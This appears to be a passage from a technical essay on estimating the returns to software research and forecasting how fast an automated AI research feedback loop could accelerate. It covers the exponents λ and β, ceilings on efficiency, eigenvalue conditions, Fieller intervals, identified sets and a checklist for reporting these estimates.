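For a forecast of a few years, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1, which is what people usually dispute and is the right question for the distant future. A σ of 0.5 ends the acceleration almost at once, while a σ of 0.95 would allow a very large one.

The case for a low σ is that somebody eventually has to test each idea, and testing ideas for large models takes a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues note that experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

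The opposing case is that a larger and better workforce can get more out of its experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and more research might improve those extrapolations. Chan and colleagues add that AI researchers could move to approaches that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. The quality of researchers may also matter, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

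Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson stress in their 2025 analysis of automated AI research that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Each experiment could therefore keep needing less compute as research sped up. If compute per experiment fell as fast as AI labour grew, the number of experiments per researcher would stay constant. Labour's share would then never fall, and the forecast would again depend on r alone and not on σ, subject to the double counting described above.

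This argument works only if the experiments don't grow. A lab could keep them the same size by training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute. For a while, it would get many more AI researchers, though not more capable ones. Nobody has measured whether those researchers could learn enough from experiments at the old scale to improve the next, larger model, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of σ don't settle the question.

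### Before automation is complete

While people still do some of the tasks, better software speeds up only the tasks that AI does. Suppose that labour is the only input, that the tasks combine in a power function, that AI does 60 per cent of them and that the human workforce is constant. An r of 1.5 then has the effect of an r of 0.9 (0.6 × 1.5), which is below 1, so progress slows.

But the share of tasks that AI can do may be rising. Tadepalli therefore splits the condition into efficiency (research output per unit of compute on the tasks that AI does) and capability (the share of AI research tasks that it can do). Efficiency gains act like growth in the number of automated researchers, while capability gains widen the range of work they can do. Each part is the growth rate of something observable divided by the growth rate of research inputs. A ratio based on software efficiency alone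 leaves out the capability part, so it could miss an acceleration during the transition.

### How fast progress accelerates

If every input does scale with A, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). Write d for the gap λ − β, and g₀ for the growth rate when automation is complete. Setting A to 1 at that moment and solving the equation gives

A = (1 − d g₀ t)^(−1/d)

Since β = λ/r, the gap d equals λ(1 − 1/r). An r above 1 makes d positive, but its size also depends on λ. The two pairs of exponents below both give an r of 1.2, and in both cases software efficiency is tripling every year when automation is complete.

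| | λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 | λ = 1.2, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, d | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Growth rate after a tenfold gain in A | 1.12 times the initial rate | 1.58 times the initial rate |
| Time to a tenfold gain in A | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Time until progress is ten times as fast | 16 years | 4.1 years |
| Rise in A by then | 10^20-fold | 10^5-fold |
| Time until the formula gives an infinite A | 18 years | 4.6 years |

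The infinite value marks the limit of the model and is not a prediction. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an acceleration would produce. They add that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

The table also shows that the cases would differ little in the first years. A tenfold gain would take 2.1 years at a constant pace, against 2.0 and 1.7 years in the two accelerating cases. Given the errors in published rates of software progress, the slower acceleration would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

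A known r limits how fast progress can accelerate if λ is at most 1, as many modellers assume. The gap can then be no larger than 1 − 1/r, which is 0.17 for an r of 1.2. Starting from threefold progress a year, the formula takes at least about 5.5 years to diverge. The pair in the right-hand column exceeds this limit because its λ is above 1. A known r doesn't limit how slow the acceleration could be, because λ could be close to zero.

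### Ceilings on software efficiency

The smaller the gap, the further A has to rise before progress is much faster, and A can't rise forever. As Chan and colleagues say, r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

*GATE* builds in such a limit by multiplying the growth rate by the fraction of the log distance to the ceiling that remains. If the ceiling is 100,000 times today's efficiency, growth falls to half its unrestricted rate once A has risen about 316-fold. *GATE* uses 100,000 as its default and considers values as low as 50 and as high as 100 million. One of its arguments for a high ceiling compares the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 operations in thirty years of life, with a median estimate of 10^36 operations for training an AI system that matches people. The paper calls its figure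 highly speculative.

With a ceiling of this form, r > 1 no longer guarantees any acceleration. The gap must also exceed one divided by the natural log of the ceiling, which is 0.087 for the default. Applying *GATE*'s ceiling to the simple feedback loop gives these peak rates of progress, as multiples of the rate when automation is complete:

| Ceiling on A | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
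| 50-fold | No acceleration | No acceleration | 1.1 |
| 100,000-fold | No acceleration | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 100 million-fold | No acceleration | 4.0 | 68 |

With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, progress never accelerates under any of these ceilings, even though r is 1.2. This result depends on the form of the ceiling, which slows growth from the first improvement onwards. If the ceiling slowed growth only when A was close to it, progress could accelerate for much longer. Either way, a forecaster who knows r still needs the separate exponents to tell an explosion from a mild, temporary speed-up.

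### How models choose the missing exponent

Data seldom identify λ or β, so modellers have to find a value for one of them elsewhere. *GATE* takes a λ of 0.4 for human labour from Erdil and colleagues' work on Stockfish, and an r of about 1.25 from their results across several kinds of software. It then divides λ by r to get a β of 0.32.

The gap of 0.08 comes from mixing exponents from two sources. Stockfish's r was 0.825 and its β was 0.476, and using both would have made the gap negative. If AI researchers replaced people and nothing else held them back, progress would accelerate slowly with no ceiling, and not at all under *GATE*'s default ceiling.

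The research input in *GATE* is money, so it doesn't simulate that loop directly. It multiplies a λ of 0.4 by 0.35, the assumed percentage rise in research labour from one per cent more spending, which gives 0.14. Its table of inputs lists 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the lowest value, but the two seem to be swapped, because the accompanying calculations multiply 0.4 by 0.35 for the central value and 0.25 by 0.25 for the low one. Anyone borrowing these parameters should check whether λ is for labour or for money, because the λ for money gives a total return to spending of only 0.14/0.32, or 0.44.

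Eth and Davidson work from the ratio instead. They start with historical estimates of r and adjust them for compute and other factors to estimate the return if only AI labour grew. Adjusting for compute means testing a/β instead of λ/β. Davidson has said he thinks the return more likely than not passes the threshold even after that adjustment. Such adjustments bring the estimate closer to what the forecast needs, but each requires a number that is hard to estimate from historical data, such as labour's share of the exponent. An adjusted r also doesn't determine the speed.

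Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) study the speed by simulating the feedback loop over ranges of its uncertain parameters. A range represents the uncertainty better than a single value, but it adds no information about exponents that the data can't separate. If r is 1.2, β ranges from 0.1 to 1 as in *GATE*, and progress starts at threefold a year, the formula diverges between 4.6 and 46 years after automation. That whole spread comes from the assumed range for β, so more data on r would not narrow it.

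### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues give the most concrete recent projection. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years if r stayed at its estimated level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Their supplement shows how they get there. The assumed λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, which are averages over three fields, leave a gap of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the pace takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress, and add up nine doublings:

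4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The arithmetic is correct, but the speed depends heavily on the λ of 1.40. As with the earlier Bayesian estimates, a λ above 1 is hard to believe, and its size comes mostly from the prior. Keeping their r of about 1.39 and their starting speed, but choosing a lower λ, gives a much slower acceleration:

| Immediate returns, λ | Rising difficulty, β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in A by then |
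|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |

The starting speed also matters. If software efficiency is tripling every year when automation is complete, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the 17 months become 29.

Chan and colleagues say that frontier training runs can take three months or more, but in their projection the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, and by the end a doubling takes about two weeks. To keep up, labs would have to improve existing models through post-training instead of training new ones, or make their runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either could go. For simplicity, they also leave out compute and data bottlenecks. The projection fairly describes what their parameters imply, but it is much weaker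 evidence about when a tenfold pace would arrive, because a λ of 0.5 fits the idea of duplicated work better and would make that pace take more than twice as long to reach.

### Several kinds of research at once

A single r is also not enough when several technologies speed each other up. For example, software research needs chips, and AI can help design better ones. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derived the general condition for such networks, which Cunningham and colleagues restate for AI. The condition uses a matrix with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry is the percentage by which one technology's absolute rate of improvement (dA/dt, for software) rises when the level of another rises by one per cent. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. For a matrix like this, that eigenvalue is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale a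 set of values without changing their proportions.

For example, suppose that software has an r of 0.8 and chip design an r of 0.3, so that neither could accelerate alone. Let AI do all the research in both fields, with the amount of AI labour proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency. If β is 0.5 in both, λ is 0.4 for software and 0.15 for chips, and the matrix is

[ 0.90, 0.40 ; 0.15, 0.65 ]

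with the semicolon again separating the rows. The 0.90 in the top left, for instance, is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.05, so the two fields together accelerate. In this simple case the test amounts to adding the two total returns, which sum to 1.1.

If one per cent better chips add only half a per cent to AI labour, the dominant eigenvalue drops to 0.975 and progress slows, although both total returns are unchanged. A forecaster therefore needs to know the return in each field and the strength of every link between the fields. Chan and colleagues also report Davidson and colleagues' result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate.

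The eigenvalue does not measure delays, which differ a lot between the two fields. A lab can use better software on all its chips almost immediately. In *GATE*, better hardware designs improve only newly made chips, while the existing stock wears out at 30 per cent a year. New factories take a further 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. A loop through hardware could therefore make progress accelerate in the long run but contribute little in the first year or two.

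Money creates more loops, because better AI raises revenue, which pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1:

- the software loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms;
- the loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable;
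- the loop in which revenue pays for the compute that runs experiments and AI researchers.

If the software loop contributes 0.6 and the two money loops contribute 0.24 and 0.21, the sum is 1.05 and progress accelerates, even though the software loop is far too weak to cause this alone. The total return enters only part of this sum, and calculating the two money loops requires five more elasticities, such as the effect of AI capability on output.

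Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Software efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities did not, for example because data for other kinds of work ran short. If each further one per cent of software efficiency raises broad capabilities by less than the last, with the effect shrinking by 0.3 per cent each time, broad capabilities accelerate only if the gap λ − β exceeds 0.3. The gap is large enough with Chan and colleagues' exponents, but with the same r and a λ of 0.5 it is only 0.14, and algorithms would improve ever faster while progress in broad capabilities slowed.

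## How to report the total return and its uncertainty

Most forecasters take r from somebody else's work, so they depend on how the original researchers reported it. The usual format is an estimate followed by a standard error, which can be very misleading for r. Erdil and colleagues estimated the total return for US productivity at 0.245, and their bootstrap of 100 runs gave a standard error of 17.4. Taken literally, this means r could easily be 15 or −15. Another 100 runs could have given a very different standard error, because the true one is infinite.

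### A ratio with a denominator near zero

The standard error of r is unreliable because r is λ divided by β, and β may be close to zero. In the US fit, β was 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51, so zero is 2.2 standard errors away. If the errors are normal, β falls within 0.1 of zero in about 0.3 per cent of samples, and within 0.01 in about 0.03 per cent. Samples ten times closer to zero are ten times rarer, but their r is about ten times larger and its square about a hundred times larger. The standard error is the square root of an average of squared deviations, and here that average does not converge as more samples are added. In a set of 100 runs, a single r of about 174 is enough to produce a standard error of 17.4, even if the other 99 runs agree exactly.

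Averaging r over the runs doesn't work either, because the ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no expected value (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007, *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*).

The median and other quantiles of r do exist, because each draw counts only once, however extreme it is. The simplest fix is to report the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. This suits Bayesian estimates especially well, since they already consist of many draws. But r jumps from a huge positive number to a huge negative one when β crosses zero, and a draw in which λ and β are both negative gives an ordinary-looking r. Researchers should therefore also report how many draws had a λ or β at or below zero.

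### Fieller intervals and profile likelihoods

The statistician E. C. Fieller found an interval for ratios that avoids dividing by β. If the true ratio is r, then λ − rβ is zero. So for each candidate value of r, we can calculate λ − rβ from the estimates and check whether it is further from zero than chance would explain. The Fieller interval contains every r that passes this test:

(λ̂ − r β̂)² ≤ q² (s_λ² − 2rc + r² s_β²)

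Here λ̂ and β̂ are the estimates, s_λ and s_β are their standard errors, and c is the covariance of their errors (the correlation times both standard errors). The multiplier q is 1.645 for a 90 per cent interval and 1.96 for 95 per cent.

Von Luxburg and Franz explain the result with a picture. Here, the picture has β on the horizontal axis and λ on the vertical axis, so each value of r is the slope of a line through the origin. An ellipse around the estimate represents its likely error. The values of r that pass are the slopes of the lines that hit the ellipse. If the whole ellipse lies to the right of the vertical axis, these slopes form a bounded interval. If the ellipse crosses that axis without containing the origin, β could be zero, and the slopes form two unbounded pieces with a gap between them. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line hits it and the data rule out no value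 of r.

The table below shows this calculation for US productivity. We assume that the errors in λ and β have a correlation of 0.974, which is the correlation between the two data series.

| Way of reporting | Total return for US productivity |
|---|---|
| Estimate and bootstrap standard error | 0.245 ± 17.4 |
| Fieller, 90% | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Fieller, 95% | −0.50 to 0.31 |
| Fieller, 99% | Anything below 0.34 or above 0.64 |
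| Median and standard error, given λ > 0 | 0.251 ± 0.056 |

The Fieller intervals are much more informative than the bootstrap standard error. Their upper end hardly changes between the 90 and 95 per cent levels, so the data provide fairly strong evidence that r is no more than about 0.3, but they constrain how low it could be much less. At the 99 per cent level the interval becomes unbounded, and the values above 0.64 come from combinations in which both exponents are negative. A researcher may have good reasons to dismiss those combinations, but the report should then give those reasons alongside the interval.

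Von Luxburg and Franz say people often avoid Fieller's method because its results don't look like normal confidence intervals. However, they cite proofs that any method that always gives a bounded interval for a ratio, as plain standard errors and percentiles do, may fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The choice of method matters little when β is far from zero. For Stockfish, where β is more than seven standard errors from zero, the 90 per cent interval is 0.58 to 1.09 with Fieller's method and 0.58 to 1.07 with the plain standard error.

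Fieller's formula assumes normal errors, so a profile likelihood is better when the likelihood is lopsided. For each candidate r, the researcher sets λ equal to rβ, fits the remaining parameters by maximum likelihood, and records the log-likelihood. The 90 per cent interval contains every r whose log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the overall maximum. Like Fieller's, this interval can be unbounded.

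Erdil and colleagues' likelihood test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13. Because λ = 0 and r = 0 are the same hypothesis, this test already gives one point on the US profile likelihood for r. The p-value is above 0.10, so a 90 per cent interval from the profile likelihood must include zero, as the Fieller interval does.

The last row of the table looks far more precise than the others only because it leaves out the 6 runs in 100 with a negative λ. If Erdil and colleagues had counted those runs as an r of zero, the 5th percentile would have been zero rather than roughly 0.16. Reporting "0.25, given that research effort raises productivity" is reasonable, but the small standard error would be misleading without that condition.

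### Keeping λ and β together

Forecasting how fast progress would accelerate requires λ and β as well as r. Researchers often publish a separate range for each exponent, but separate ranges don't show that a high λ goes with a high β.

Suppose the data fix r at exactly 1.2 but do not constrain λ, which a researcher assumes is between 0.2 and 1. Then β, which equals λ/1.2, ranges from 0.17 to 0.83. A forecaster who receives only these two ranges and draws a value from each independently will sometimes combine a low λ with a high β, or a high λ with a low β. The table assumes that the draws are uniform and that software efficiency is tripling every year when automation is complete.

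| | λ and β drawn together | λ and β drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Total return, r | Always 1.2 | 0.24 to 6 |
| Gap, λ − β | 0.03 to 0.17 | −0.63 to 0.83 |
| Share of draws in which progress slows down | None | 38% |
| Earliest time at which the formula gives an infinite A | 5.5 years | 1.1 years |

The independent draws give a 38 per cent chance of a slowdown when acceleration is certain. Some of them also produce explosions five times as fast as any that the data allow.

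The same thing happens with real estimates, but the effect is smaller. Treating the errors in Stockfish's two exponents as independent raises the standard error of r from 0.15 to 0.20. Dividing one central value by the other can also mislead. For linear programming, Erdil and colleagues' median λ divided by their median β is 0.98, but the median of r itself is 1.08, on the other side of the threshold. Chan and colleagues' separate averages of λ and β over three fields imply an r of 1.39, but the three central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so their average must be at least 1.43.

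The solution is to publish the draws, with λ and β from the same draw in the same row. If that isn't possible, a forecaster can draw r and λ separately and calculate β as λ/r. This works well when growth has been steady, because the data then contain no information about λ. When growth has been slowing, r depends on λ, as in Jones's estimates for the United States, and only the full set of draws preserves that dependence.

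Each row should also include the growth rate of software efficiency used to calculate r. If effort triples every year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 1 and a doubling every 7.6 months, while a tenfold gain implies an r of 2.1 and a doubling every 3.6 months. A simulation that draws r and the starting speed separately would sometimes combine the high r with the slow start, although no single growth rate implies both.

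The draws also let readers answer questions the researchers didn't ask. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put log-uniform distributions on their parameters, so each doubling of a parameter is equally likely, and simulated the results. They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20 per cent that it would compress at least ten. Those two percentages aren't enough to calculate the chance of a tenfold pace within two years. Davidson and Houlden let readers enter their own inputs on a website, which is the best alternative to publishing the draws.

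### Separating the sources of uncertainty

The prior, the choice of measure and the choice of model can each change r by more than the sampling error does, and each needs its own line in the results:

| Source of uncertainty | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | An interval that allows for β near zero | Stockfish: 0.58 to 1.09 |
| Influence of the prior | The intervals before and after the data, and the result with a different prior | Linear programming: 0.03 to 37.5 before, 0.25 to 3.10 after |
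| Choice of measure | A separate estimate for each plausible measure | Language models: 1.9 from publication data, 0.96 from OpenAI's inputs |
| Choice of model | A separate estimate for each plausible model | Stockfish: 0.83 from the fitted equation, 2.4 from the ratio of growth rates |

One reason to report the sources of uncertainty separately is that more observations of the same kind reduce only the sampling error and the influence of the prior.

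A combined interval also hides how much the result depends on the researcher's choice of weights. Suppose a researcher combines the two estimates for language models. The publication-based estimate has a 90 per cent interval wholly above 1, while the estimate from OpenAI's inputs is just below 1 and has no interval. If the researcher treats the second estimate as exact, the combined probability that r exceeds 1 is roughly the weight on the first. A reported 70 per cent chance of acceleration would then largely restate the researcher's decision to give the publication-based estimate 70 per cent of the weight. Such weights can be sensible, but the researcher should show them to readers.

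Averaging across models is worse when the models contradict each other. Whitfill and Wu fitted two production functions to the same four labs and got elasticities of substitution of 2.58 and −0.10. The average, 1.24, would suggest that researchers and compute are mild substitutes, which neither estimate supports. Whitfill and Wu rightly report the two results separately.

Erdil and colleagues recommend weak priors where little independent information exists, because researchers often form their beliefs about a field from the same history they are about to analyse. A prior based on those beliefs would count the evidence twice.

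Finally, two values of r may differ because they measure different things. Chan and colleagues use r for the return to labour alone, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for the return to all inputs together. According to a summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for limited compute, with about two thirds of the weight on compute, cuts the effective return roughly threefold and puts it below 1, which would turn 1.9 into about 0.6. Listing both numbers under "r" in one table would make the evidence look more contradictory than it is.

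### Identified sets

When the data can't determine r, a researcher can report every value that the data and some stated assumptions allow. Economists call these values the identified set, and Charles Manski developed this approach. Unlike a confidence interval, the identified set doesn't shrink as more data of the same kind accumulate. The researcher can narrow it only by adding an assumption or finding a new kind of data.

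Take a lab whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year. Each row of the table below drops one assumption from the row above.

| Assumptions | Identified set for r |
|---|---|
| Steady threefold progress, staff growing 2.5-fold, labour's cost share between one third and two thirds | 1.00 to 1.09 |
| The same, with any cost share | 0.92 to 1.20 |
| The same, with staff growth anywhere from twofold to threefold | 0.92 to 1.58 |
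| The same, with software progress anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold | 0.34 to 3.3 |
| The same, but g_A may rise or fall by up to 10 per cent a year, with β at least 0.1 | 0 to 4.8 |

The table lets readers stop at the last row whose assumptions they believe. It also shows how much each assumption matters. Not knowing the cost share adds only about 0.2 to the width of the set, while not knowing the rate of software progress adds about 2.3, which is a reason for new studies to measure software progress.

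The midpoint of an identified set isn't a best guess. In the fourth row the midpoint is about 1.8, but the data don't make 1.8 more likely than 0.5. The last two sets are arguably too wide to help anyone make a decision, which reflects the state of the evidence. A researcher can address this by adding a subjective probability distribution and labelling it as one, whereas publishing 1.8 alone would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

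Real growth rates have sampling errors too, so the ends of each set are uncertain. A careful report would put a confidence interval around both ends.

### A conclusion that depends on one growth rate

Cunningham and colleagues use r to ask whether AI progress is already feeding itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In their model, progress feeds itself if

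r × e × 6.5 > 1

where e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when the log of software efficiency rises by 1. They get it from the relationship between training compute and index scores, by assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute.

With r at 1, e must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues give an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

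To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That works out to ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. Because this is below 15 per cent, they conclude that progress is probably not yet feeding itself, though they describe the calibration as very rough.

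They calculate an r of 1 by assuming threefold software progress a year. The next table repeats the calculation with the other rates they list, which are 1.5-fold for pre-training at small scale and 3.5-fold and tenfold for all of training. It keeps the growth of effort at threefold and leaves the 6.5 unchanged.

| Yearly software progress | r | Required rise in effort per point | Does 9% meet it? | Productivity gain over 16 points that would meet it |
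|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | No | 790-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | No | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13.5% | No | 8.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | Yes | 3.2-fold |

The conclusion reverses if software progress exceeds about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. Chan and colleagues cite this calibration as evidence that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they don't mention the growth rate it is based on.

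The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, gives about 4 per cent per point. That is below the threshold even with tenfold progress, and software efficiency would have to grow almost 50-fold a year to reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues add that a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by less, because labour is only part of that effort. If labour accounts for a third of effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

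However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of each extra point is rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the figure for the last 4 would be 17 per cent, which is above the original threshold.

Varying all these numbers independently would repeat the mistake of drawing λ and β independently. Suppose an analyst estimates software progress by subtracting compute's contribution from the rise in the index. The index rises by 15 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold. If each unit of log compute adds 6.5 points, compute contributes 9.8 points and software the remaining 5.2, so the required rise in effort is 21 per cent per point. If each unit adds 5 points, software contributes 7.5 and the requirement is 15 per cent, which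 gives a range of 15 to 21 per cent. Combining each value of a unit with each of the two resulting rates of software progress would widen the range to 11 to 27 per cent, but neither extreme is consistent with the 15-point rise in the index.

### A checklist

A report of the total return should include:

- the exact quantity, meaning the return to all inputs or to labour alone, and the efficiency of training or of running AI systems;
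- the growth rates of software efficiency and effort, in logarithms and for the same years;
- an interval that allows for β near zero, any condition such as λ > 0, and the share of draws that violated it;
- the prior, if there is one, and the result with a different prior;
- separate results for each plausible measure and model, with the weights if the researcher combines them;
- joint draws of λ, β and the growth rate of software efficiency;
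- the threshold that r has to exceed for the forecast in question.

Applied to Stockfish, most of this fits into one paragraph:

The total return (r) to all measured effort on the chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 was about 0.83, with a 90 per cent Fieller interval of 0.58 to 1.09. Erdil and colleagues fitted the research production function to 255 observations by maximum likelihood, without a prior. Efficiency, measured as the increase in speed that would produce the same gain in Elo rating, grew by 55 per cent a year, while effort, measured as tests per day, grew by 23 per cent. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives 2.4, but that method assumes steady progress, and Stockfish's was slowing. The interval covers only sampling error. If a doubling in speed were worth 80 Elo points instead of 99, r would be 1.02, and a different noise model could also change the estimate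 substantially. λ differs significantly from zero (p = 0.004), although effort may partly respond to progress. The errors in λ (0.39) and β (0.48) have a correlation of about 0.5, so forecasts should draw the two together. If software research were fully automated and effort rose in proportion to efficiency, progress would accelerate only if r were above 1, which this interval doesn't rule out. Applying the estimate to AI research also assumes that such research resembles work on a chess engine.
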